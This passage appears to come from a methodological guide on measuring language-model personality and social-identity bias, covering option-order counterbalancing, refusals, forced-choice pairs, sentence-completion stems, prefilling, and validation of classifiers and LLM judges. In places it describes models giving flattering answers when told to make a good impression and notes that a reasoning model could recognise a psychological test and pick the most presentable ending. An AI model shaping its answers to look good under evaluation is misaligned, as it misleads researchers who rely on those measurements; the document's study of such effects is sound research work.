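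The number of runs needed to cover every order grows quickly with the number of options, reaching 120 for five options. Cyclic permutation needs only five, because it moves each option one place along until it has appeared in every position. This would scramble a rating scale, so the natural design there is to run the scale in both directions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the scale in half of the samples, which requires no extra samples if the researcher already planned to sample repeatedly.

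Counterbalancing is usually a better use of a fixed budget than repeating one order. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and co-authors in which GPT-4 judged other models' answers. At the same cost, its judgements agreed with those of human judges 60.9% of the time with repeated sampling and 62.5% with counterbalancing. The gain is small, but repeating one order can't remove a bias that is the same every time. Telling the model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias either. If token probabilities are available, the researcher can estimate the model's preference for each letter and correct for it.

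Removing the bias doesn't make the answers right. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out that, on questions with correct answers, a model can give the same wrong answer in every order.

### Refusals

How often a model refuses depends partly on the items. Lee and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory to eight mostly small models, which refused 54% of the items when they could reply freely and 31% when they had to choose an option. They refused 3% of the advice scenarios when they could reply freely and none when they had to choose. These models are now old, so the difference between the questionnaires is more informative than the rates.

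The simplest way to get a full set of answers is to regenerate each invalid answer until a valid one appears, as Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) did in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*. They acknowledge that this may make the results less authentic, because items such as "insult people" can trigger a model's safety training. If a model refuses such an item nine times and then answers "not at all similar", its record will look the same as that of a model that gave this answer at once.

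Leaving out refused items can also distort the score. Suppose a model scores 5 on seven items of a ten-item scale and refuses the other three. Its average is 5.0 if we drop the refusals and 4.4 if we count them as the midpoint, 3. Using the midpoint is hard to defend, since declining to rate a statement isn't the same as being neutral about it. Reporting the score for the answered items, the refusal rate, and the range of scores that the missing answers would allow (here, 3.8 to 5.0) is more honest. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* treats "N/A" responses as a measurement in their own right.

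Refusals also interfere with counterbalancing. If a model answers an item in only two of three orders, averaging the two brings back the position effect the design was meant to remove. The study of the Korean model dropped any item with an incomplete set of orders, following a rule set before testing.

### Computing the score

On a five-point scale, the researcher subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6 and then averages all the items. Suppose a model's raw answers average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. The reverse-keyed average becomes 2.6, and with equal numbers of each kind, the trait score is 3.4. The raw answers average 3.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint, and this difference measures how far the model leans towards the high end of the scale regardless of the item's content. The model would have scored 4.2 on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed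 items.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied this method to 56 chat models and about 21,000 people who had taken the same 300-item Big Five inventory. Leaning towards one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, but 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every item. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, leaned less than the open-weight ones but still more than the average person.

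The share for models would also be high if they had real but very similar traits. However, most of their trait scores were close to the middle of the scale, which doesn't suggest strong traits.

This bias also undermines a common check on questionnaires. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the items of a scale agree, and researchers usually consider a value above about 0.8 good. Models reached 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with almost no reverse-keyed items, but alpha turned negative on balanced scales. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern when they read token probabilities instead of generating answers, and when they reversed the answer scale for every item.

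Reversing the scale for every item only replaces one fixed order with another. Averaging results over both directions would cancel a preference for high numbers or for the last option, but not a preference for the word "agree". Balanced items cancel all three. Neither method would cancel a preference for the middle of the scale.

### Paired forced choice

Reverse-keyed items don't stop a model from giving flattering answers, because it can agree with "I make friends easily" and disagree with "I avoid people". Pairing statements matched for desirability makes this harder.

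Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was on a nine-point scale. On a sample of trait words, the two models' ratings correlated at .95 with human ratings. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements for the test, with the two statements in each pair rated within 0.18 points of each other. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another is "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself". The nine models tested used a seven-point scale to show which statement was more accurate and by how much. When they were told to make a good impression, all 45 Likert scores (five traits for each model) shifted significantly, but only four of the 45 paired scores did.

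The paired scores matched the characters' intended profiles somewhat less well than the Likert scores did, though most of the correlations were still .50 or higher. The comparison slightly favoured the Likert version because it collected 60 answers and the paired version collected 30.

The pairs resist flattery partly because they barely measure how favourable a profile is overall. In each of the 30 pairs, the statements both point towards the desirable end of their traits or both towards the undesirable end. A model that improved equally on all five traits would therefore hardly change its choices, whether the improvement was real or flattery. Pairing desirable statements with undesirable ones would measure how favourable the profile is overall, but would also make the flattering answer obvious again. Simulations in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*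 (2024) support this, with the two formats converging on the same information, including social desirability, when there are many items and a mixture of positive and negative statements.

Li and colleagues used blocks of three statements with similar desirability and gave each block to six models in all six possible orders. A positively keyed statement scored +1 if the model ranked it first, 0 if second and −1 if third, and a negatively keyed one scored the reverse. Consistency was between 0.78 and 0.93, compared with 0.33 to 0.85 for a Likert version, but the two ranges come from different formulas, so they don't show that forced choice is more reliable. For each pair of statements, the forced-choice index is the share of the six orders in which the model gave its more common ranking of the two. It therefore can't fall below 0.5, and the models were more consistent than one that ranked at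 random, which would score about 0.66.

The study also found much lower extraversion scores with forced choice, which the researchers consider closer to the models' real characteristics. The scores may also be lower because the model has to rank one statement last in every block. If a model strongly favours conscientious and agreeable statements, it will often rank sociable ones last, even if it would have agreed with them on their own.

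### The arithmetic of relative scores

When the scores on several scales must add up to a constant, they become negatively correlated whatever the respondents are like. Suppose there are k scales with equal variance σ², and let c be the average covariance between two different scales. Because the total never changes, its variance is zero. The variance of a total is also the sum of all the variances and covariances, so

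kσ² + k(k − 1)c = 0.

This gives c = −σ²/(k − 1). Dividing by σ² gives an average correlation of −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two scales and −0.25 for five, as in a Big Five test. A researcher who found this pattern in a set of models might conclude that agreeable models tend to be less open, even though the scoring alone would produce this pattern.

*It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples of people who took matched tests in both formats, found meaningfully lower correlations between scales with forced choice, but the degree of dependence varied considerably between tests.

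Psychometricians can reduce the problem by fitting a statistical model instead of counting wins. Okada and colleagues used Thurstonian item response theory. It assumes that a statement's hidden appeal depends on the respondent's trait level, and that the probability of choosing one statement over another depends on the difference in their appeal. Fitting this model to many respondents places their scores on a common scale. Okada and colleagues had up to 900 completed questionnaires, one for each combination of model, character and instruction. Someone who tests three chat models without assigned characters has far too few respondents to fit such a model, and should use the win counts only to rank the traits within each model.

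## Running and scoring a sentence-completion task

With an open stem, most of the difficult decisions come after the model answers. For example, in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had language models finish sentences that began with "We are" or "They are", then tested whether the sentences about "us" were more positive than those about "them".

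### Writing the stems

A stem should set the topic without supplying the answer. "Women are lucky because", from Loevinger's test, contains a judgement and leaves only the reason open. "We are" leaves nearly everything open, but allows irrelevant completions. "They are" doesn't have to refer to people, so a completion about a pair of shoes can enter the data as a statement about an outgroup.

For comparisons, it helps to write stems in pairs that differ by one word, so that any positive or negative tone in the rest of the wording affects both equally. The available pairs depend on the language. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, repeated the experiment in Mandarin, which has a default written form of "they" (他们) and a feminine one (她们) that sound the same. This let them compare two outgroups that English refers to with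 the same word. They also wrote stems of the form "As X, we are" and "As X, they are" for 240 social groups.

A researcher should use several pairs of stems, because the results from one pair may depend on its particular wording. Hu and colleagues also tried pairs such as "We typically" and "They typically", and "We believe" and "They believe", and got similar results.

Traits need more elaborate stems. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026) presents the 20-stem Developmental Sentence Completion Test, which draws on the psychologist Robert Kegan's theory that adults differ in how they make sense of experience. At stage 3, for example, people organise their thinking around others' expectations, and at stage 4 around their own values. Xiao and colleagues took ten kinds of situation from an established interview, such as loss, success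 and conflict, and used a language model to draft candidate stems for each. Two of the researchers independently picked stems, and they kept only those both had chosen.

Each situation has one stem in the first person, such as "When a promise is broken", and one about somebody else, such as "When a person feels they were treated unfairly by their supervisor". The researchers included the third-person stems because people who give respectable answers about themselves may reveal more when they write about another person. These stems also give a chat model less reason to reply that it is an AI and has no supervisor.

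Even carefully written stems vary in how useful they are to the rater. When 83 people took the test, "When both choices feel right" carried about a quarter of the total weight in a statistical model that predicted their final stages. "When what used to work no longer works" was less useful because some people at stage 3 gave answers that looked like stage 4, perhaps because the stem itself describes someone who has outgrown a habit. A pilot with a few dozen completions per stem will reveal the worst stems. If nearly every ending falls into the same category, the stem can't distinguish one model from another.

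### Presenting a stem to a base model and a chat model

A base model needs only the stem, but a chat model usually needs an instruction too. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) note in a preprint of their study that GPT-4 typically responded to a stem with no instruction by saying that the message seemed to have been cut off.

Asking GPT-4-style chat models to help finish the sentence didn't solve the problem. The preprint lists ten random completions of "we are". In five of them "we" were ready for a challenge, and in three "we" were ready or there to assist the user. Raising the temperature didn't make the completions more varied. The request also changed the meaning of the stem, since the "we" in "We are here to assist you" refers to a customer service team, not a social group.

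Hu and colleagues put a random sentence from C4, a large collection of web text, before the instruction to generate a sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". This made the completions much more varied, but they also partly reflect the added text. For example, if the random sentence comes from a hotel's website, the model may well write as the hotel's staff.

Hu and colleagues argue that random contexts introduce no bias in aggregate. This is reasonable when comparing "We are" with "They are" in the same model, and Liu and colleagues made it safer by using the same context sentences for both. But it doesn't justify comparing a base model given only the stem with a chat model given a context sentence and an instruction. A few models could handle both prompts, and the longer prompt moved their scores in different directions. Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct showed less bias in favour of "us"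 and less against "them", while one version of Google's PaLM 2 showed more of both.

The difference in prompts weakens the study's conclusion that models trained on human preferences show less bias than their base versions, because the preference-trained models also received the longer prompt. Three model families provide better evidence, since their instruction-tuned versions could also continue a bare stem. In these families, the tuned models were less negative about "them" but not significantly less positive about "us". Researchers comparing a base model with its chat version should give both the longer prompt at least once to see how much of the difference remains.

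### Starting the model's reply

Researchers used to have a neater solution called prefilling, which meant writing the stem as the opening of the chat model's own reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a help page from mid-2025, explains that Claude would continue from where the supplied text stopped. A researcher could therefore give a chat model the words "We are" without instructing it to complete a sentence.

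Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefilling, whichever company's servers they run on, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog for a developers' toolkit. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that a prefilled reply produces an error on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and recommends written instructions instead.

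Temperature is also becoming harder to control. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many companies' models, warns that Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list both prefilling and temperature settings as possible causes of errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Other companies' rules differ and also change, so researchers should check the current documentation before designing a study that relies on either feature. Anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own hardware avoids these restrictions, because they control all the text the model receives, including the start of its reply, and can set any temperature.

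### Hidden reasoning and spontaneity

Sentence-completion tests for people depend on quick answers. Xiao and colleagues gave models the same instruction that people get, which is to answer with "the first thought that comes to mind".

Many current models can't straightforwardly follow instructions to complete a sentence with the first thing that comes to mind. Anthropic says that Claude reasons before its final answer and that developers receive the reasoning steps in encrypted form. On Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, reasoning is always on but the model decides how much to do, so one completion may follow long deliberation and the next may follow none. While reasoning, a model could draft several endings, recognise the stem as part of a psychological test and choose the most presentable ending, and the researcher would see only that ending.

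A completion written after reasoning is still a fair sample of what the model outputs, but we can't call it spontaneous, and spontaneity was the traditional reason for preferring stems to questionnaires. Where a model allows it, the researcher can run the stems with and without reasoning and compare the endings. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, has a setting that turns off reasoning at the start of a reply. Otherwise, the researcher should at least record which completions included reasoning.

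### Length, temperature and filtering

Hu and colleagues limited each completion to 50 tokens, which is enough for most single sentences, and set the temperature to 1. A temperature of 1 is a sensible default for estimating how often a model produces each kind of ending, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

They also used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, in this case 95%. In the earlier example, "look", "feel" and "smile" have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A total of 95% keeps all three, but a total of 90% excludes "smile". A researcher studying rare hostile completions should therefore set the total to 100%, or at least report it. Where developers recommended settings for their models, Hu and colleagues used those instead, so some of the differences between models may come from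 the settings.

The next step is to remove unusable text. Hu and colleagues dropped sentences with fewer than ten characters or five words, and sentences that shared a run of five words with another sentence. They kept generating until they had at least 1,000 distinct sentences per stem. The filters generally removed between 40% and 70% of the raw sentences.

The rule about shared words changes the measure from how often the model writes positive completions to what share of its distinct completions are positive. Suppose a model completes "We are" 1,000 times. In 600 runs it writes "We are ready to tackle any challenge", and in the other 400 it writes 400 different sentences, of which 100 are positive. Before filtering, 70% of the completions are positive. The rule removes all but one copy of the repeated sentence, leaving 101 positive completions out of 401, or 25%.

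Duplicates from separate runs are valid data. If a model gives the same ending 600 times, that is the main finding about the model. The filter may also affect the two stems unequally. In the preprint, 30–40% of the "We are" sentences passed the filter for most models with the bare prompt, compared with 40–50% of the "They are" sentences. The safest course is to remove fragments, keep duplicates, and report a version without duplicates as a check.

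### What the "We are" and "They are" study found

The preprint covers 56 models and the journal version covers 77, of which 56 received the bare stem. For each model, Hu and colleagues collected 2,000 filtered sentences, half for each stem. They labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative using a version of the language model RoBERTa that other researchers had trained to recognise sentiment in tweets.

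They then fitted two logistic regressions for each model. The first one predicts the probability p that a sentence is positive:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁ × Ingroup + β₂ × Variety + β₃ × Length

Ingroup is 1 for "We are" sentences and 0 for "They are" sentences. Variety is the number of different words in the sentence divided by the total number of words. Variety and length are rough controls for text quality. Since p / (1 − p) is the odds of a positive sentence, e raised to the power β₁ is an odds ratio, the odds for "We are" divided by the odds for "They are". The second regression does the same for negative sentences, with "They are" coded as 1. Hu and colleagues call the first odds ratio ingroup solidarity and the second outgroup hostility.

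Of the 56 models given the bare stem, 52 showed significant ingroup solidarity and 50 showed significant outgroup hostility, at a threshold of 0.05 divided by the 112 tests. The pooled odds ratios across all 56 were 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. Most chat models, tested with the longer prompt, had odds ratios below 2, and several showed no significant bias.

### An odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities

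Hu and colleagues write that "We are" sentences were 93% more likely to be positive, based on an odds ratio of 1.93. Most readers will take this to mean that the probability was 1.93 times as high, which is wrong unless positive sentences are rare.

Suppose 30% of a model's "They are" sentences are positive. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.93 gives 0.83, and converting back gives a probability of 0.83 / 1.83, or about 45%. The table compares the correct figure with the misreading for three starting points.

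| "They are" sentences that are positive | "We are" sentences, odds 1.93 times higher | "We are" sentences, if the probability were 1.93 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 19% |
| 30% | 45% | 58% |
| 60% | 74% | 116% |

The misreading can't be right in general, because in the last row it would give a probability above 100%. 45% is still much higher than 30%. But the same odds ratio corresponds to a gap of 8 points in the first row and 15 in the second, so a researcher should report the percentages for each stem beside the odds ratio.

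### Does the score mean what it is said to mean?

A negative sentence about "them" isn't necessarily hostile. For example, "They are living in terrible conditions" is negative but sympathetic. One of the "We are" sentences that the classifier labelled as negative is an apology for an inconvenience, not an attack on the speaker's own group. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't meant to identify hostility in single sentences, and they rely on comparing large sets of sentences.

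That comparison would mislead if the two stems simply led to different subjects. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues sorted the sentences of 51 models into 60 topics and found that "We are" and "They are" did differ in topic. They then added topic to the regressions. Solidarity remained in 44 of the 51 models, and hostility in 37. They describe the results as largely unchanged, which seems fair for solidarity but a little generous for hostility, given that only six of 56 models lacked it before. (The two sets of models aren't identical, so the counts are only roughly comparable.)

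Hu and colleagues also scored human writing in the same way, using sentences beginning with "We are" and "They are" from four large collections of web text that developers use to train models. The odds ratios were 1.68 for solidarity and 1.70 for hostility. Solidarity didn't differ significantly from this human level in 44 of the 56 models, and hostility didn't in 42. A non-significant difference doesn't mean that two numbers are equal. Web text also includes many company pages where "we" refers to a business selling something, so these ratios are a baseline for how people write on the web rather than how they would finish the sentence if asked.

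The best evidence that the score measures group bias in a model's training text comes from an experiment by Hu and colleagues. They further trained models from three older families on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. This raised the models' pooled odds ratios from 1.86 to 4.61 for solidarity and from 1.83 to 6.50 for hostility. When they repeated the training on the smallest GPT-2 model, leaving out all positive sentences about "us" and all negative sentences about "them", both biases fell to about the original model's level or lower.

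In a third part of the study, Hu and colleagues took 25,395 sentences that began with "We are" or "They are" from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. The odds ratios for solidarity and hostility were 1.80 and 1.57 in the models' sentences, and 1.86 and 2.58 in the users' sentences.

These results show that the same pattern occurs outside the test, but not that the test predicts which models display it most, because the analysis pools the models instead of matching each one's conversations to its own completions. The users' hostility may also have influenced the replies. The finding about users may not hold in other languages. When Liu and colleagues examined Chinese conversations from one of the same collections, they found no significant bias in the users' sentences but clear bias in the chatbots'.

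### Word lists and trained classifiers

The cheapest way to score completions is to count words from a list of positive and negative terms. The same text always gets the same score, but this method largely ignores context. One of the models trained on tweets wrote that "we" are a leader in the fight against the sexual abuse of children. A word count would probably score this sentence as negative because of "fight" and "abuse", although the sentence praises the speaker's group.

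Trained classifiers such as the one based on RoBERTa handle context better, but they can make systematic errors on text that differs from their training examples. Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten other scoring methods, including word lists, and found broad agreement. This supports the direction of the result, but the methods could still all share an error, such as treating sympathy as negativity.

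The choice of what to score can matter more than the choice of classifier. Liu and colleagues collected 297,600 completions from ten Chinese models and scored each one for sentiment and for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. Instruction-tuned models often showed smaller differences in sentiment between "we" and "they" than base models, but the differences in toxicity tended to persist. The feminine form of "they" also drew higher toxicity scores than the default form in several models, even where sentiment differed little. These differences were small, with the toxicity gap between "we" and "they" typically between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

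### How scoring errors distort a comparison

Liu and colleagues took the majority vote of three sentiment classifiers, which matched human labels on 83.5% of 200 random sentences. Whether this is good enough depends on which sentences the classifiers mislabel.

Let p be the true share of positive completions. Suppose the classifier recognises a share s of the positive completions and wrongly labels a share f of the others as positive. The share that it reports is

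observed = s × p + f × (1 − p).

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a true share of 30% appears as 31%, and a true share of 45% appears as 41.5%, so a real gap of 15 points shrinks to 10.5. If s and f are the same for both stems, the observed gap equals the real gap multiplied by s − f, which is 0.7 here. A researcher who knows s and f can recover the true share with p = (observed − f) / (s − f).

Errors that differ between the stems are worse, because they can create a gap where there is none. Suppose 30% of the completions are positive for both stems, and the classifier correctly labels 80% of these. If it also wrongly labels 15% of the other "We are" sentences as positive, but only 10% of the other "They are" sentences, the measured rates will be 34.5% for "We are" and 31% for "They are", an odds ratio of 1.17. Many of the odds ratios that Liu and colleagues report lie between 1.0 and 1.2. Their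 effects may well be real, since they appear in nearly all the models, but a check that pools both stems can't rule out differing error rates as the cause. Splitting the 200 sentences by stem wouldn't settle the question either, because with 100 sentences for each, the margin of error on the agreement rate is about 7 points either way.

There is a simple test for this kind of error. The researcher takes each completion, swaps "We are" for "They are" or the reverse, and scores it again. Any systematic change in the labels comes from the pronoun and not from what the model wrote. (Some sentences will stop making sense after the swap and have to be left out.)

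### Human coders

Researchers usually check automatic scores against human ones, but human raters don't always agree with each other. On the Developmental Sentence Completion Test, their agreement depended heavily on the text being scored. Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro play 23 characters, each based on a published description of someone at a particular stage. Two raters scored 46 of the simulated sets of answers and agreed very closely (weighted kappa 0.927). When three raters scored the answers of 83 real people, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.31. All three gave the same stage to 23 people, two of the three agreed on 52, and each rater chose a different stage for the remaining eight.

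The two kappas exaggerate the contrast because they treat near misses differently. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when one rater chooses stage 3 and another chooses the transition between 3 and 4, while Fleiss' kappa counts this as a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.49 to 0.81 on the real people's answers. Raters also agree more easily on cases that are far apart, and the simulated characters covered stages 2 to 5 while the real people clustered in the middle.

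Even so, real answers were evidently harder to score. When Xiao and colleagues had Gemini rate each answer separately, it rated a simulated stage 4 character at stage 4 on almost every item, but its ratings of real people's answers varied from item to item. A scoring system that works on simulated characters may therefore fail on ordinary text.

Coders need written rules with examples, and they should label the sentences independently before discussing them. In Liu and colleagues' check, three of the researchers discussed each sentence until they agreed on a label. This may produce better labels, but it hides how often they would have disagreed. It also helps to conceal which model wrote each completion and, where the grammar permits, to blank out the stem. Otherwise, the pronoun could influence a coder who expects hostility towards "them".

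### LLM judges

LLM judges score both completions and answers to open questions. In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewrote the Big Five Inventory as open questions because reversing the order of the options had changed many of a model's answers. The new format had no options to reorder, but its scores depended on an AI rater.

Xiao and colleagues' test shows why a judge's success on simulated text is weak evidence that it can score real people's answers accurately. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 each identified the intended stage for all 138 simulated sets of answers. On real people's answers, the LLM evaluator matched the human raters' stage 46% of the time and came within half a stage 83% of the time.

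The researchers then compared 29 models, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Each model completed all 20 stems once, in a single prompt, and Gemini rated every set of answers three times. No human raters took part. Gemini tended to place newer and larger models at higher stages. It placed Claude Opus 4.6 at stage 5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, at stage 2.

The three ratings measure only how consistently Gemini scored the same text. Without several sets of answers from each model, we can't tell how much a model's answers would vary if it took the test again, or whether a half-stage difference between two models would recur.

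Style may account for part of the trend. The instructions allowed a single word, a phrase or a paragraph, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave single words such as "Disappointed" and "Relieved". Gemini cited this brevity when it assigned the low stage. GPT-3.5 Turbo had followed the instructions, though, and one word contains very little evidence of any stage. (Gemini was also one of the 29 models, but it placed its own answers at stage 4, below those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.)

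A different judge might have changed the ranking. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had language models from seven companies score the same 1,946 transcripts of executives answering analysts' questions. All the models were given the same definitions, scales and instructions, and ran at a temperature of zero. Across 13 measures, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged only 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity.

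Stricter rules may not fix this. To measure how specific the executives' answers were, Boustanifar and Mansouri told the models which kinds of words to count and to divide the total by the length of the text. Agreement fell to 0.23, the lowest of all, presumably because language models are poor at counting words in long texts. Restricting the comparison to cases where both models reported high confidence didn't help either.

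These transcripts averaged about 3,900 words, and judges may well agree more when scoring a single sentence. The order in which the measures ranked for agreement is probably a more useful guide than the exact figures. Different judges are likely to rank completions similarly for sentiment, but researchers can't assume this for integrity or stages of development. Agreement between judges also doesn't mean that other methods would give similar results. The models' average sentiment scores correlated at only about 0.3 with those from an established word list.

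Averaging several judges helps more with ranking texts than with scoring them. The average of the seven judge models ranked the transcripts reliably for ten of the 13 measures, but the scores themselves were stable for only five, because some judges are consistently more generous than others. If the same judges score every text, this doesn't change the ranking, but a different panel would give higher or lower scores throughout. A researcher who averages judges can more safely report that model A's completions are friendlier than model B's than that model A scores 3.8 out of 5.

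### Validating a judge

To find out how accurate a judge is, the researcher has to compare its verdicts with labels known to be right, or at least with careful human labels. Some popular statistics can be computed without such labels, but they don't measure the judge's accuracy. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this with short science answers constructed so that the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether each answer contained each of ten points. A version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no data was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

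The coefficient was low because the answers were fairly similar in quality, not because Claude judged them badly. In Zhu's simulations with the same rate of error, it varied from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed. Running the judge repeatedly with the same prompt doesn't solve the problem either. This measures only the randomness in the judge's output, so a judge that always makes the same mistake will look perfectly reliable.

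Claude was wrong in 4.7% of its verdicts, mostly because it was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. A researcher who finds such a pattern can rewrite a few rules instead of replacing the judge.

To check the judge's labels on a sentence-completion task, a researcher can draw a random sample of completions from each combination of stem and model, with extra examples of any rare label. Two people code the sample without seeing the judge's labels. The researcher then reports false positives and false negatives separately for each stem. If a judge misses 5% of the hostile "They are" sentences and 25% of the hostile "We are" sentences, an overall accuracy of 90% would conceal that difference, which is a serious problem when comparing the two stems.

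It is also worth rewording the judge's instructions and repeating the scoring with a judge from a different company. If the conclusion changes, the researcher should report both results. Saving every raw completion, including those the filters removed and those the judge failed to score, lets researchers score the whole set again with a better judge. Failures to score aren't random. Claude's output was unusable for 30 of Zhu's 210 answers, and all 30 came from three of the 15 questions.

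## Do the two formats give the same result?

The two formats often give different results, but most of the evidence concerns open answers rather than sentence completion. No study appears to have given models the same content as both open sentence stems and forced-choice items. The closest experiments compare a questionnaire with either open answers or fill-in-the-blank items that list options.

These experiments also measure different kinds of result. Switching formats may change a model's answer to a single item, its average score on a trait, its rank among other models, or the order of its own values, and any of these can change without the others.

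### Answers to single items

Röttger and colleagues compared multiple-choice and open answers on the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each proposition has four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. They ran the test on ten models in January 2024. The models are now old, but the experiment is still one of the most careful of its kind.

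The researchers first listed the options without telling the models that they had to choose. Four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one for only 75.8% of the propositions. The researchers then tried four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was to answer only with the label, and the strongest included a warning that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. With these instructions, the same version of Mistral answered every time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the instructions included threats, and two versions of GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers whatever the instruction. Whether a model received a score therefore depended partly on how hard the researchers pushed it to choose. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that used this test had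 also pushed models to choose, often without publishing the exact prompt.

For the open answers, Röttger and colleagues used the two models that had given the most valid answers, Mistral and a version of GPT-3.5. Instead of offering options, they asked the models to write something, such as a personal blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. They used ten wordings of each format and compared the majority answers. GPT-3.5 switched from agreeing in multiple choice to disagreeing in open answers on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. GPT-4 classified the open answers and matched human labels on at least 99% of a sample of 200, so classification errors can't explain the result.

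All the switches go from agreement to disagreement, so a change of political opinion is an unlikely explanation. The researchers report that both models became more right-leaning and libertarian in open answers. On economic propositions, for example, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes went from left to right. But the political direction of such switches depends on which propositions a model agreed with to begin with. Both models had come out on the left in multiple choice, so they had presumably agreed with more left-wing propositions than right-wing ones. A general tendency to disagree when writing, or to agree when choosing, would then move them to the right even if economic opinion played no part.

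The two conditions also differed in ways besides the list of options. The multiple-choice prompt included the warning about the user's job, while the open prompt asked for a piece of public writing that took a clear stance. Without the instruction to take a clear stance, many of the open answers might have taken no side. Didenko and colleagues mention a spot check in another study, CDEval, in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 expressed no preference. Six answers is a very small sample, but the 100 invalid responses that Röttger and colleagues examined showed a similar pattern.

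Changing the wording within one format also changed the models' answers. In multiple choice, small changes to the opening question, such as "your view" instead of "your opinion", made Mistral contradict itself on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. Under two of these wordings, GPT-3.5's positions on the test's political map were further apart than those of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. In open answers, Mistral contradicted itself on ten propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13. These counts include every proposition with any contradiction among the ten wordings, whereas the format counts use the stricter standard of comparing majority answers. The format effect is therefore more than wording noise, but open answers weren't stable either. They may also look more stable than they are, because a model that disagrees with nearly everything has few chances to contradict itself.

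*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) reports more reassuring results. Models were relatively consistent, with some exceptions, across paraphrases, translations and uses, including both multiple-choice and open answers. The study reduces each open answer to a stance before comparing it, so an answer full of reservations can count as consistent with a plain "agree". Röttger and colleagues also reduced open answers to stances, so this step can't explain why their result differs. A more likely reason is that this study used new questions written by GPT-4, but nobody has tested this.

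The study also found that models were about as inconsistent as its human participants. That comparison covers only paraphrases and related questions on the same topic, because the researchers had trouble finding people willing to write open answers. We therefore don't know how often people would change sides between the two formats.

### Average scores

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* tested four models on two versions of a 60-item Big Five inventory in Chinese. One version used the usual agreement scale, and the other had a blank to fill with one of five options, from "never" to "always". Each model completed each version 100 times. Each trait has 12 items, so scores range from 12 to 60.

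| Conscientiousness, average of 100 runs | Agreement scale | Blank with options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.12 | 48.72 |
| DeepSeek | 56.42 | 59.09 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 38.58 | 40.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.48 | 45.82 |

On the agreement scale, GPT-4o scored almost 20 points higher than Llama, but when the models filled in a blank, the gap was only 3 points. These are averages of 100 runs with fairly small spreads, so random sampling can't account for the change in the gap.

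The effect on variance was inconsistent. The variance of GPT-4o's openness score rose from 3.60 to 9.48, while ChatGLM's variance fell on all five traits. Lower variance isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model that always answered "often", whatever the item, would have zero variance.

We can't attribute any of these changes to the blank, because the new version also replaced agreement with frequency. A respondent who occasionally takes the lead might answer "disagree" to "I often take the lead and act like a leader", which scores 2. The same respondent would fill the gap in "I ___ take the lead and act like a leader" with "occasionally", which scores 3. This may partly explain why all four models scored 1.6 to 5.7 points higher on extraversion with the blank. Separating the two changes would have required a third version that kept the full sentences and asked for a frequency. The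 conversion also produced some strange sentences, such as "I ___ am a person who lacks imagination".

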